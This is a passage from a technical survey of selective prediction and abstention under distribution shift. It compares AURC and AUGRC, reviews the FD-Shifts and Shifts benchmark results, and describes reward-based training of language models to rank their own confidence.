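Label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the typical appearance of each class does not, is easier to correct. In flu season, for example, more patients have flu but their symptoms are the same as before. Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018) consider this type of shift in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*. A developer can multiply each class probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one and rescale the results to add up to 1. If 10% of the original patients had flu and 30% do now, a prediction of 50% becomes 79%. When the new frequencies are unknown,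 the developer can use an existing method to estimate them from the unlabelled inputs.

Fog and noise change the appearance of the images themselves, so this correction does not apply to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

Arora and colleagues offer some evidence that a learned response to price can carry over to unfamiliar material. They tested a model trained only on mathematics using AbstentionBench, a collection of questions, many without a reliable answer, on subjects such as history and medicine. They measured abstention with F1, which is high only if a model declines most of the questions it should decline and few of the others. F1 rose from 0.472 with the instruction for c = 0.2 to 0.677 with the one for c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary instruction-following model of the same size. The instructions therefore still changed how cautious the model was, but F1 does not measure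 whether its caution matched the stated prices.

### When the price is unknown

Few users can name a value for c. Shrikumar and colleagues say that in many applications people instead limit abstentions or set a performance target. They cite a British screening programme for diabetic eye disease, whose guidelines require automated systems to detect at least 85% of cases and clear at least 80% of healthy patients. Such targets apply to the predictions as a whole, so they are hard to translate into a value of c for each patient.

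The usual reply is to report results over a range of prices. A reader of the corrupted-digit results does not need an exact c, only a judgment about whether it lies below 0.28, above 0.67 or in between. A reliability frontier gives the same freedom, because the priced score depends only on the success rate S and the error rate E:

score = c + (1 − c)S − cE

If one method has more successes and fewer errors than another, it scores higher at every abstention price between 0 and 1. The price can change which method ranks higher only when one has more successes and the other has fewer errors.

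Arora and colleagues' experiment with the game Minesweeper includes both situations. A language model uncovered squares on a grid and had 12 turns to find every safe one. Hitting a mine was an error, and running out of turns without hitting one was a fallback. They trained separate versions at different prices and tested them on 500 new puzzles:

| Price in training | Success | Error | Fallback |
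|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |

The version trained at 0.5 beats the first two at every value of c. It also scores slightly higher than the version trained at 0.75 until c reaches about 0.90, so a model need not do best at the value of c used in its training. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning a safe fallback led the model to positions from which it was easier to finish the puzzle. The version trained at 0 made most of its errors late in the game, when stopping safely earned nothing and a risky move might still win.

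Using a range of values for c does not help if some abstentions are more useful than others. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), describes partial abstentions, in which a language model says it cannot answer and then guesses anyway. A single value of c cannot suit both these and plain refusals.

The value of an abstention can also fall as a system abstains more often. At the strict threshold, the system would send 52% of corrupted digits to the fallback, compared with about 12% of clean ones. A hospital with just enough doctors to handle the smaller share would have delays with the larger one, and each further referral would be worth less. A value estimated under normal conditions may therefore be too high during a shift, when the system abstains most.

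## Scores that average over every threshold: retention curves, AURC and AUGRC

Researchers who compare methods usually don't know which threshold later users will choose or how much those users will value an abstention. They can avoid choosing a threshold by measuring a system at every possible one and averaging the results.

### Retention curves in the Shifts dataset

Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, built a dataset from services of the internet company Yandex, where distribution shift occurs naturally. It has three tasks:

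- Weather: predict the temperature or the type of precipitation from 123 measurements and forecasts. The training data cover tropical, dry and mild climates, and the shifted test data cover snowy and polar ones later in the year.
- Translation: translate English into Russian. The training text is mostly news and parliamentary speech, and the shifted text is Reddit posts full of slang and errors.
- Driving: predict where nearby vehicles will move over the next five seconds. The training scenes are from Moscow in dry weather, and the shifted ones include Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor and precipitation.

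Malinin and colleagues argue for judging accuracy and uncertainty together, as Jaeger and colleagues later did. Their weather results show that detecting a shift is a different task from detecting errors. One measure of disagreement within an ensemble separated shifted from familiar inputs with an AUROC of 84%, compared with 66% for the ensemble's ordinary confidence, but ordinary confidence was better at indicating which predictions were wrong.

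Their main tool is the error-retention curve, which shows how the error changes as a model's least certain predictions are passed to a person who is always right. The evaluator starts with all the model's predictions, replaces them with the true labels one at a time, least certain first, and records the mean error over the whole dataset at each step. The curve plots this error against the share of predictions retained. A smaller area under the curve is better.

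When each prediction is either right or wrong, the height of the curve is the generalized risk. In the 100-input example, the height is 6% when the system retains 76% of its predictions.

A model can reduce the area under the retention curve by making smaller errors or by ranking them better. In the driving task, one ensemble had a larger average error than another (65.2 against 56.7 on the study's likelihood-based measure) but a smaller area (10.6 against 15.2), because its uncertainty scores were better at identifying the predictions with large errors.

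Malinin and colleagues worried that the area can depend much more on accuracy than on the quality of the uncertainty scores, especially when most errors are similar in size. They therefore added a second curve based on "acceptable" predictions, such as a predicted temperature within one degree of the true value. At each retention level, precision is the share of retained predictions that are acceptable, and recall is the share of all acceptable predictions that the system retains. The curve plots F1, the harmonic mean of the two, and a larger area under it is supposed to be better.

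### AURC and the weight of a confident error

AURC is the most common average of this kind. To calculate it, an evaluator sorts the predictions from most to least confident, finds the error rate (the selective risk) among the first one, the first two and so on, and averages these rates. AUGRC instead averages the generalized risk, which is the number of accepted errors divided by the total number of inputs.

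Suppose a model makes five predictions and gets one wrong. The table shows how the two areas depend on where that error ranks.

| Position of the error | Selective risk after accepting 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 predictions | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1st (most confident) | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | 0.457 | 0.20 |
| 2nd | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | 0.257 | 0.16 |
| 3rd | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | 0.157 | 0.12 |
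| 4th | 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5 | 0.090 | 0.08 |
| 5th (least confident) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5 | 0.040 | 0.04 |

When five predictions are ranked by confidence and one is wrong, moving the error from first to second place lowers AURC by 0.20, while moving it from fourth to fifth lowers AURC by 0.05. Each of these moves lowers AUGRC by 0.04. The scores differ because selective risk divides the number of accepted errors by the number of accepted predictions, while generalized risk divides it by the total number of predictions. If the system has accepted only one prediction and it is wrong, the selective risk is 100% and the generalized risk is 20%.

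*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula for AURC as a weighted error rate, in which an error has weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of inputs with lower confidence. The average weight over all inputs is 1. The weight is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the confidence ranking and rises without limit towards the top. In AUGRC the weight is G, which never exceeds 1.

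On a test set of 10,000 images, such as CIFAR-10's, an error in 10th place weighs about 66 times as much as one in 9,000th place in AURC, but only about 10 times as much in AUGRC.

One or two confident errors can therefore decide a comparison. Here are three lists of ten predictions:

| | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positions of the errors | 1, 10 | 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 70% |
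| Failure AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC | 0.303 | 0.149 | 0.259 |
| AUGRC | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

List C has lower accuracy and a worse ranking than list A, but a better AURC. This is because the error at the top of list A is accepted at every threshold and makes up a large part of the accepted group at strict thresholds.

### Five requirements

Traub and colleagues used a similar example with 20 predictions to argue that AURC is a poor basis for comparing methods. They set out five requirements for a score that averages over thresholds:

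- Task alignment: the score depends on both the classifier's performance and the quality of its confidence ranking.
- Monotonicity: if one of these improves and the other stays the same, the score improves.
- Ranking interpretability: the score measures a ranking by how many swaps separate it from the ideal order, as AUROC does.
- Flexible confidence: the score works with any confidence score, including one from a separate model.
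- Flexible errors: the score works with other measures of error, such as one that gives rare classes equal weight.

By their assessment, only AUGRC meets all five. These are the main failures they found in the other scores:

| Score | Requirements it fails |
|---|---|
| AURC | Monotonicity, ranking interpretability |
| Excess AURC | Monotonicity, ranking interpretability, flexible errors |
| Failure AUROC | Task alignment, monotonicity, flexible errors |
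| Brier score and log-likelihood | Monotonicity, flexible confidence, flexible errors |
| Shifts F1 area | Monotonicity, flexible errors |

The Brier score and log-likelihood measure how well predicted probabilities match outcomes. They fail monotonicity because they also depend on calibration, so a system can get a worse score without any change in its accuracy or its ranking.

Excess AURC subtracts the ideal AURC, which the same predictions would have if all the errors ranked last. The result still depends on accuracy, although it is meant to measure only ranking. If confidence is random, AURC equals the error rate, and the ideal AURC is (1 − acc) + acc ln(acc), where acc is accuracy. Excess AURC is then about 0.18 for a classifier with 80% accuracy and 0.05 for one with 95%, although their confidence scores are equally useless.

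The Shifts F1 area has a less obvious fault. A model that makes no errors scores lower than one that gets 44% of its predictions wrong but ranks all its predictions perfectly. With a perfect ranking, the area equals 2·acc·[1 + ln(¼(1 + 1/acc))], which peaks at about 0.71 when accuracy is about 0.56 and falls to 0.61 when accuracy is 1.

This happens because F1 includes recall. At 50% retention, a model that is always right retains only half of its acceptable predictions, so its recall is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.67. A model with 56% accuracy and a perfect ranking retains 89% of its acceptable predictions, which gives an F1 of 0.94. The turning point at 56% accuracy applies to perfect rankings. If confidence is random, the area keeps rising with accuracy, from 0.48 at 56% to 0.61 at 100%. The fault therefore matters most for systems that rank their errors well.

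### AUGRC from two random inputs

When each prediction is scored as either right or wrong, AUGRC depends only on accuracy and failure AUROC (R). To derive the formula, we draw two inputs at random and use the first one's confidence as the threshold. This makes every level of coverage equally likely, as the average requires. AUGRC is then the probability that the second prediction is wrong and has higher confidence than the first.

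This can happen in two ways. The first prediction may be correct and the second wrong, which has probability acc(1 − acc). The wrong one then has the higher confidence with probability 1 − R. Or both may be wrong, which has probability (1 − acc)², and the second has the higher confidence half the time. Adding the two gives:

AUGRC = (1 − R)·acc·(1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

Traub and colleagues interpret the formula slightly differently, as the probability that two random inputs are both errors, or that only one is an error and it has the higher confidence. That probability is twice AUGRC, because either input could be the error. The factor of two doesn't affect rankings.

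AUGRC ranges from 0 to ½. Random confidence gives ½(1 − acc), and a perfect ranking gives ½(1 − acc)². Subtracting the perfect-ranking value leaves (1 − R)·acc·(1 − acc), which still depends on accuracy. Dividing that by acc(1 − acc) gives exactly 1 − R, so an evaluator can completely separate ranking quality from accuracy.

A model can make up for lower accuracy with a better ranking:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
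|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Contribution of ranking, (1 − R)·acc·(1 − acc) | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| Contribution of accuracy alone, ½(1 − acc)² | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| AUGRC | 0.036 | 0.043 |

Model 1 scores better even though it makes a third more errors. Model 2 would need a failure AUROC of about 0.81 to match it. Near Model 1's values, one percentage point of accuracy changes the score about as much as 1.6 points of failure AUROC. This ratio comes from the formula, not from anyone's estimate of how harmful errors are.

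The formula also helps explain the Shifts results. In the weather classification task, single models had an average accuracy of 55.5% and a retention area of 0.180, while an ensemble had 57.3% and 0.164. If the area uses the plain error rate, the formula gives a failure AUROC of about 0.67 for the single models and 0.70 for the ensemble. Slightly more than half of the reduction in area then comes from the ensemble's higher accuracy, and the rest from its better ranking.

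When two confidence scores come from the same classifier, accuracy is the same for both, so AUGRC must rank them in the same order as failure AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, confirms the formula linking AUGRC to AUROC to within 0.00001 on its own results. It therefore reports AUROC and does not count AUGRC as independent support. AUGRC can add information only when the methods change the classifier's predictions as well as its confidence.

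### The 2024 comparison

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, wildlife photographs, tissue slides, and a set of broad object categories called BREEDS. The scores included the softmax maximum, entropy, several versions of Monte Carlo dropout, and methods that train a network to estimate its own reliability. For each dataset, they drew 500 bootstrap samples (random samples of the test images, with repeats allowed) and ranked the confidence scores on each sample.

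Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six datasets. The ranking under each score was stable in significance tests, so chance in the choice of test images does not explain the changes. The main comparison selected some training settings separately for each score, which could account for part of the difference. Rankings still changed when both scores used the same settings. On BREEDS, for example, the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout predictions fell from fifth place to ninth.

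A stable difference shows that the choice of score matters, but not which score is right. To decide that, Traub and colleagues rely on their five requirements and on a comparison of two methods on clean CIFAR-10 images. The methods are dropout entropy and the reservation score from Deep Gamblers, which trains a network to learn when to abstain. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a better failure AUROC. In the full results, AURC nevertheless ranked it eighth and dropout entropy fifth, while AUGRC ranked it third and dropout entropy seventh.

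Four of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors on the 10,000 images were among the most confident 27% of its predictions, and those four greatly raised its AURC. Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident errors of both methods and found pictures that were ambiguous or had the wrong label. A method may therefore get a worse AURC for being right about a mislabeled image. This is their strongest practical argument, because a test set can easily contain a few bad labels, and a good classifier is likely to be confident on some of those images.

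On corrupted CIFAR-10 images (CIFAR-10-C), AURC and AUGRC put all 13 methods in the same order when averaged over the five severities. This is probably because corruption causes so many errors that the few made with the highest confidence no longer decide the order. The choice between the two scores may therefore matter less on CIFAR-10-C than on clean images.

### Thresholds that nobody would use

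AUGRC gives the same weight to a system that answers 5% of inputs as to one that answers 95%. If coverage is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100%, the expected priced score is (1 + c)/2 − AUGRC, where c is again the value of an abstention. Under that assumption, AUGRC ranks systems in the same order as their average priced score, whatever the value of c.

The parameter c drops out only because the threshold is random. Someone who knew c would use it to choose a threshold and would not care how the system performed at other thresholds.

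This can reverse the choice between two models. Malinin and colleagues wanted systems that reject no more than 5% of inputs. Model 1 in the example above makes errors on 20% of inputs, so even if every input it rejected was an error, at least 15% of inputs would be silent failures. Model 2 makes errors on 15% of inputs, so its silent failures can't exceed 15%. Model 2 is therefore at least as good whenever no more than 5% of inputs are rejected, although its AUGRC is worse.

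Experiments have shown similar disagreements. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports an experiment with Monte Carlo dropout in which one policy was better at 50% to 70% coverage and had the better area under the selective-risk curve, but missed more critical cases at 80%. *One Score, Two Decisions* compared two confidence scores for matching terms to database entries. One score did better over the whole curve, but the other was ahead by 8.2 percentage points at the study's 10% operating point. Neither difference was statistically clear.

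Malinin and colleagues reported F1 at 95% retention as well as the areas under the retention curves. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC that leaves out irrelevant ranges of coverage or risk. Either is better than an average over every threshold when the intended coverage is roughly known. Their main drawback is that researchers must choose the retention level or range before they see the results, or they could pick the one that suits their method.

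### Whether confident errors deserve extra weight

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes AUGRC as a way to reduce a bias toward low coverage, but that bias is useful to some users. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considered AUGRC for classifiers that face changing malware, but kept excess AURC as a main score because the study focused mainly on confident errors, which stay accepted as the user makes the threshold stricter. The choice had a limited effect, since the two scores ranked the systems similarly (rank correlation 0.91).

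This is a reasonable argument for a system that will act alone on only its most confident predictions. Generalized risk can't be higher than coverage, so the thresholds that accept less than 10% of inputs can together add at most 0.005 to AUGRC, even if every prediction they accept is wrong. The same thresholds can add as much as 0.1 to AURC. A user who plans to accept only the top 10% would do even better to measure the selective risk at that coverage, after checking the labels of the most confident errors.

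If answers are scored only as right or wrong, neither area reflects how harmful each error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves this for AURC with two systems whose errors occupy the same positions in the ranking. For example, each system might make one harmless error and one dangerous error, with the dangerous error ranked near the top by the first system and the harmless one ranked there by the second. Their risk-coverage curves are identical, so their AURCs are equal, but the first system is worse because it lets the dangerous error through at more thresholds. The paper also shows that AURC can strictly favor the more harmful system. The equality holds for any score based only on the order of right and wrong answers, so AUGRC in its usual form has the same limitation. An evaluator who knows how harmful each error is can include that in the error measure, which is the purpose of the fifth requirement.

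### Differences in calculation

Published areas with the same name are not always comparable. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) compares two ways of adding up AUGRC. The simple average, used in the tables above, is higher than the area under straight lines between the points by the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test inputs. In the five-prediction example with the error first, AUGRC is 0.20 by the simple average and 0.18 by the straight-line method. The difference is tiny with 10,000 images, but on small tests it can change which model scores best. When several predictions have equal confidence, the paper averages over all their possible orders, since otherwise the result would depend on how the software sorted them.

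Some papers don't state which range of coverage they used. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier study that reported the same AURC, 0.311, for two different signals on 300 problems. The identical scores would make sense if the area stopped at 73.7% coverage, because both signals accept the same 221 problems first. But the earlier study also gave 0.068 as the best possible AURC. At its accuracy of 63%, the best possible value is about 0.01 if the area stops at 73.7% coverage and about 0.08 over the full range, so neither range fits both reported figures. The reproduction calculated the area both ways.

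Combining several test sets causes a larger problem. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) splits its data into five parts and points out that the average of the five AURCs can differ considerably from a single AURC calculated on all the predictions together. Pooling mixes confidence scores from models with different calibration settings.

The same issue affects averages over the 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. In an extreme case, a model gets every image right in one condition and every image wrong in another of the same size. The separate AUGRCs are 0 and 0.5, so their average is 0.25 whatever the confidence scores are. If the evaluator pools the images, AUGRC is 0.125 when the model is less confident on the condition it gets wrong, and 0.375 when it is more confident there. Only the pooled score shows whether confidence falls as the images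 get harder, which matters to anyone who will use one threshold for all conditions.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to systems with two confidence scores on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Its version, DS-AURC, uses the lowest risk found across pairs of thresholds at each level of coverage. DS-AURC is never higher than the ordinary AURC. It is an optimistic bound, because choosing the best pairs requires the correct labels for the test data.

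Small samples also add error to AURC estimates. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual estimate is biased but approaches the true value as the sample size n grows, with an error that shrinks roughly as √(ln n / n). An older substitute called SELE does not reliably approach the true value. The researchers tested batches of 8 to 1,024 examples from image and text datasets and left distribution shift to future work.

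### Training on AURC

Because AURC is a weighted error rate, developers can also use it as a training loss. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned networks for 30 rounds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to minimize an estimate of AURC. They replaced each example's right-or-wrong score with its cross-entropy, a standard training loss, and multiplied that by the example's AURC weight. For a ResNet18 network, the AURC on CIFAR-10 was 0.0447, compared with 0.0497 with ordinary cross-entropy. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the AURC was 0.0653 compared with 0.0665. SELE did equally well as a loss on CIFAR-10, at 0.0447, so a poor estimate of AURC can still be a good training loss. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) compares the weighting to inverse focal loss, which gives confident examples more influence on training.

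Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, apply the idea to language models that state a confidence with each answer. Their reinforcement learning method, RLSR, does not need a fixed penalty for abstention. Plain AURC penalizes errors but gives no credit for correct answers, so they add the AURC weight to the reward when an answer is right and subtract it when the answer is wrong. The weight also depends on the ranking of the entire dataset, which is too slow to recompute at every step, so they rank answers within each training batch of 32 answers to each of 48 questions. In such a batch, the most confident answer gains or loses about 7.9, and the least confident gains or loses almost nothing.

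They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two fairly small open models, either on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, or on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems. They compared RLSR with RLVR, which rewards only correct answers, and RLCR, which also rewards accurate confidence. These are the AURCs for Qwen, where lower is better:

| Training data | Test questions | Before training | RLVR | RLCR | RLSR |
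|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HotPotQA | Similar | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| HotPotQA | Other subjects | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| BigMath | Similar | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BigMath | Other subjects | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

RLSR has the lowest AURC in every row. When the subject changed, rewarding only correct answers made AURC worse than before training. The three trained models were about equally accurate when they answered everything, so most of RLSR's advantage seems to come from better ranking. To check this, Luo and colleagues compared the models on HotPotQA questions that all three got right or all three got wrong. RLSR's average confidence was 0.37 higher on the correct answers than on the wrong ones, compared with 0.06 for RLCR and 0.02 for RLVR.

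RLSR's better ranking came with less accurate confidence. On HotPotQA, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.24 for RLSR and 0.05 for RLCR. RLSR's reward helps explain the larger gap. An answer with probability p of being right earns (2p − 1) times its weight on average. If the other answers in the batch stay the same, the model earns more by raising its confidence whenever p is above one half and lowering it whenever p is below. The reward therefore doesn't encourage the model to state 0.7 when its chance of being right is 70%. Chow's rule requires true probabilities, so a user would have to recalibrate the confidence before applying it.

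Luo and colleagues also tested the HotPotQA models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a target of 75% accuracy. They chose each threshold on 1,272 questions and applied it to 1,273 others. RLVR could not reach the target at any threshold. RLCR answered 1.4% of the test questions with 72.2% accuracy, and RLSR answered 3.0% with 78.9%.

These percentages correspond to about 13 correct answers out of 18 for RLCR and 30 out of 38 for RLSR. With so few answers, RLSR's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 64% to 89%, so we can't tell from this test whether it meets the target. Its threshold was already a stated confidence of 1.0, so a user who needs fewer errors can't set a stricter one. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that training on an average over all thresholds does not guarantee better coverage at a particular target risk. They suggest maximizing coverage at that risk directly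 when developers know it in advance.

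## Whether abstention still catches errors when images are corrupted

Abstention prevents silent failures only if wrong predictions get lower confidence than correct ones. Corruption can weaken this ranking as well as lower accuracy, so a system may make more errors and catch a smaller share of them. Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to test which confidence scores still separate wrong predictions from correct ones under such shifts. The AURC values below are multiplied by 1,000, a common convention in this area, so 93 means 0.093.

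### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues trained classifiers on six image datasets. They tested them on familiar images and on up to three kinds of shifted ones:

- Corruption: the 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, and the same corruptions applied to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.
- Sub-class shift: images that belong to a known class but show an unfamiliar version of it, such as an animal breed absent from the training data or tissue slides from another hospital.
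- New-class shift: images that belong to none of the classes the classifier knows. Some resemble the training images, such as CIFAR-100 objects shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Others, such as house numbers, are completely different.

They used a fairly small convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer, a newer type of network that had already learned from ImageNet. They compared 12 confidence scores on the CNN and nine on the transformer. These included the softmax maximum, entropy, several dropout scores and the Deep Gamblers reservation score, along with other specialized methods:

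- ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true class.
- The maximum logit is the largest of the network's raw outputs, before the softmax layer rescales them.
- Mahalanobis distance measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training classes.

### Why the target should be errors

Jaeger and colleagues test whether confidence scores detect a classifier's errors rather than unfamiliar images, because a classifier still gets many shifted images right. On CIFAR-10, their CNN correctly classified 94.3% of clean images and 72.8% of corrupted ones.

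Suppose a detector recognises every corrupted image in an equal mix of clean and corrupted ones, and the system declines all the corrupted images. The detector's AUROC for detecting shift is 100%. Declining those images catches 83% of the CNN's errors but also rejects 44% of its correct predictions, so the failure AUROC is only 70%.

The label "unfamiliar" is also hard to define for corrupted images, because nobody can say exactly how much fog makes a picture an outlier. It is much clearer whether the classifier named the right animal.

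Detecting shift can still be useful. Jaeger and colleagues accept it for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier whose errors could serve as labels. A warning that many inputs look unfamiliar could also prompt an operator to check the threshold, even if most predictions are still correct.

### Leaving out ordinary errors

A new-class test mixes familiar images with images from unknown classes. The classifier is always wrong about the unknown classes, but researchers disagree about how to treat the familiar images it misclassifies. The usual out-of-distribution test rewards a score for accepting these misclassified images. Jaeger and colleagues remove them, because penalizing a score for accepting them would make the test less focused on new classes.

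Accuracy still affects the result indirectly. If a classifier makes more errors, the evaluator removes more of the familiar images, and the unknown classes make up a larger share of the test.

That share also depends on the size of the datasets, which makes AURC hard to compare between tests. The CNN got about 8,490 of 9,000 familiar CIFAR-10 images right. Adding 10,000 CIFAR-100 images lowers accuracy to 46%, while adding 26,032 house numbers lowers it to 25%. The maximum logit separated the house numbers better (AUROC 97.6%, compared with 92.9% for CIFAR-100), but its AURC was almost twice as high for the house numbers (421, compared with 221).

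Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that a system should reject both ordinary errors and unknown classes, and that researchers should consider the two together. A score that detects one well can be bad at detecting the other. Misclassified images from known classes tend to lie between two of those classes, where the classifier gives both similar scores. Images from unknown classes can lie far from every known class, where the highest softmax probability may still be high.

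The energy score, which combines all of a network's raw outputs, can improve detection of unknown classes while worsening detection of ordinary errors. In tests with a ResNet110 network trained on CIFAR-10, using energy instead of the softmax maximum raised the AUROC for unknown classes from 89.9% to 91.2% but lowered the AUROC for ordinary errors from 90.1% to 84.7%. A new-class test that leaves out ordinary errors cannot show this loss. FD-Shifts measures ordinary errors in its other tests, so the omission mainly misleads readers who look only at the new-class results.

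Counting both kinds of failure together also has a drawback, because the result depends on their proportions. In *RCL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues used equal numbers of ordinary errors and unknown-class images in a test based on 200 ImageNet classes. A training method called LogitNorm had a better AURC than ordinary training on this mix (233 vs. 243), but a worse one on familiar images alone (43 vs. 33). A system that rarely receives images from unknown classes would therefore do better with ordinary training. Evaluators should report the two kinds of failure separately, then combine them in the proportions they expect in use.

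### A simple score holds up best

None of the specialized methods in FD-Shifts beat the softmax maximum across all the tests. The softmax maximum, with or without dropout, was the best or nearly the best score on familiar images, corrupted images and sub-class shifts. Scores from out-of-distribution research did best on new classes that were completely different from the training images, but that advantage mostly disappeared when the new classes resembled them.

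These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, with the corrupted figures averaged over the five severities:

| Network and score | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Failure AUROC, clean | Failure AUROC, corrupted | AURC, clean | AURC, corrupted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CNN, softmax maximum | 94.3% | 72.8% | 93.7% | 86.5% | 5.6 | 93.0 |
| CNN, ConfidNet | 94.3% | 72.8% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 5.3 | 88.8 |
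| CNN, softmax with dropout | 94.5% | 75.0% | 94.1% | 86.6% | 5.2 | 81.4 |
| Transformer, softmax maximum | 98.8% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 92.8% | 1.0 | 9.8 |
| Transformer, Mahalanobis | 98.8% | 93.2% | 90.4% | 86.1% | 1.5 | 16.0 |

ConfidNet ranks errors on corrupted images better than softmax with dropout does, as measured by failure AUROC. Its AURC is worse, however, because AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy, which dropout improves.

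Whether Mahalanobis distance outperforms the softmax maximum depends on the test. On the transformer, it was better at separating CIFAR-100 objects from CIFAR-10 images (AUROC 98.2% compared with 97.2%), but much worse at finding errors on corrupted images.

Changing the network made a bigger difference than changing the score. On corrupted images, the CNN's AURC ranged from 81 to 98 across the 12 scores, while the transformer's was 9.8 with a plain softmax score. The transformer had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet, and Jaeger and colleagues point out that their CNNs were not among the best available.

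Dropout lowered the CNN's AURC on corrupted images, but the transformer's AURC was 18.2 with dropout, almost double its value without it. However, the transformer with dropout also used a learning rate about 33 times as high, so dropout may not have caused the increase.

Confidence scores that did well on familiar images did not always do well after a shift. On tissue slides, the Deep Gamblers score had the lowest AURC of the 12 before the shift (4.1) but ranked tenth under sub-class shift (218). The softmax maximum moved from joint ninth (10) to joint second (143). Results on this dataset varied widely between training runs, so Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs instead of their usual five.

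They also found that rounding can make the softmax maximum look worse than it is. When a network is very confident, a computer may round its highest softmax output to exactly 1, and the system can't rank images that share this value. With standard 32-bit numbers, rounding affected 82% of the transformer's predictions on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the failure AUROC was 85.9%. With 64-bit numbers, it affected 2%, and the AUROC was 94.9%. A new method could therefore seem to beat the softmax maximum only because the comparison used 32-bit numbers.

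### From severity 1 to severity 5

Averages over all severities hide how quickly detection gets worse. In *RCL*, Zhu and colleagues report results for the mildest and harshest corruptions separately. They trained a ResNet110 network on clean CIFAR-10 images and used the softmax maximum as its confidence score:

| | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AURC | 9.0 | 53.0 | 311.5 |
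| Failure AUROC | 90.4% | 85.4% | 72.9% |
| Errors accepted when the system accepts 95% of correct predictions | 45.7% | 58.0% | 75.6% |

At severity 5, a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct predictions also keeps three-quarters of the errors. The softmax score still separates correct predictions from errors better than chance, which would give an AUROC of 50%, but much less well than it does on clean images.

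AURC rises from 53 to 312 partly because the network makes more errors and partly because its confidence scores separate errors from correct predictions less well. The published results don't include accuracy at each severity, so the size of each effect can only be estimated. One way is to assume that the confidence scores of correct and wrong predictions follow two bell curves of equal width. The failure AUROC then determines the distance between the curves, and given that distance, AURC determines the accuracy.

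Under this assumption, the FD-Shifts CNN would have an AURC of 5.9 on clean images and 86 on corrupted ones. The measured values were 5.6 and 93.

These are the estimates for ResNet110. The middle column combines the accuracy at severity 5 with the ranking quality at severity 1:

| | Severity 1 | Lower accuracy only | Severity 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy (estimated) | 82% | 51% | 51% |
| Failure AUROC | 85.4% | 85.4% | 72.9% |
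| AURC | 53 | about 230 | 312 |
| AURC with a perfect ranking | 18 | 145 | 145 |

Lower accuracy alone would cause about two-thirds of the increase in AURC, and the worse ranking adds the rest. This split depends on which change is counted first, because a bad ranking does more harm when there are more errors to rank. If the ranking got worse while accuracy stayed at 82%, AURC would rise only to about 90, and the fall in accuracy would then account for about 85% of the total increase.

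The result is similar for the FD-Shifts CNN, whose accuracy is known. Its AUGRC, calculated from accuracy and failure AUROC, rises on the same scale from about 5 on clean images to 64 on corrupted ones. The fall in accuracy accounts for 76% of that increase if accuracy is changed before failure AUROC, and 93% if it is changed after. The result is still approximate because the formula uses averages over the five corruption severities.

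On both networks, most of the increase comes from lower accuracy. But the worse ranking matters a great deal to anyone relying on abstention. If the estimated accuracy at severity 5 is right, a system that keeps 95% of its correct predictions would fail silently on about 37% of all inputs, and about 43% of the answers it accepts would be wrong.

### The distance from a perfect ranking

Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, compares a classifier with an oracle that ranks its predictions perfectly. The oracle does not correct any predictions. It accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one, so if the classifier's accuracy is a, the accuracy on accepted inputs at coverage C is:

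- 1, when C is no greater than a
- a/C, when C is greater than a

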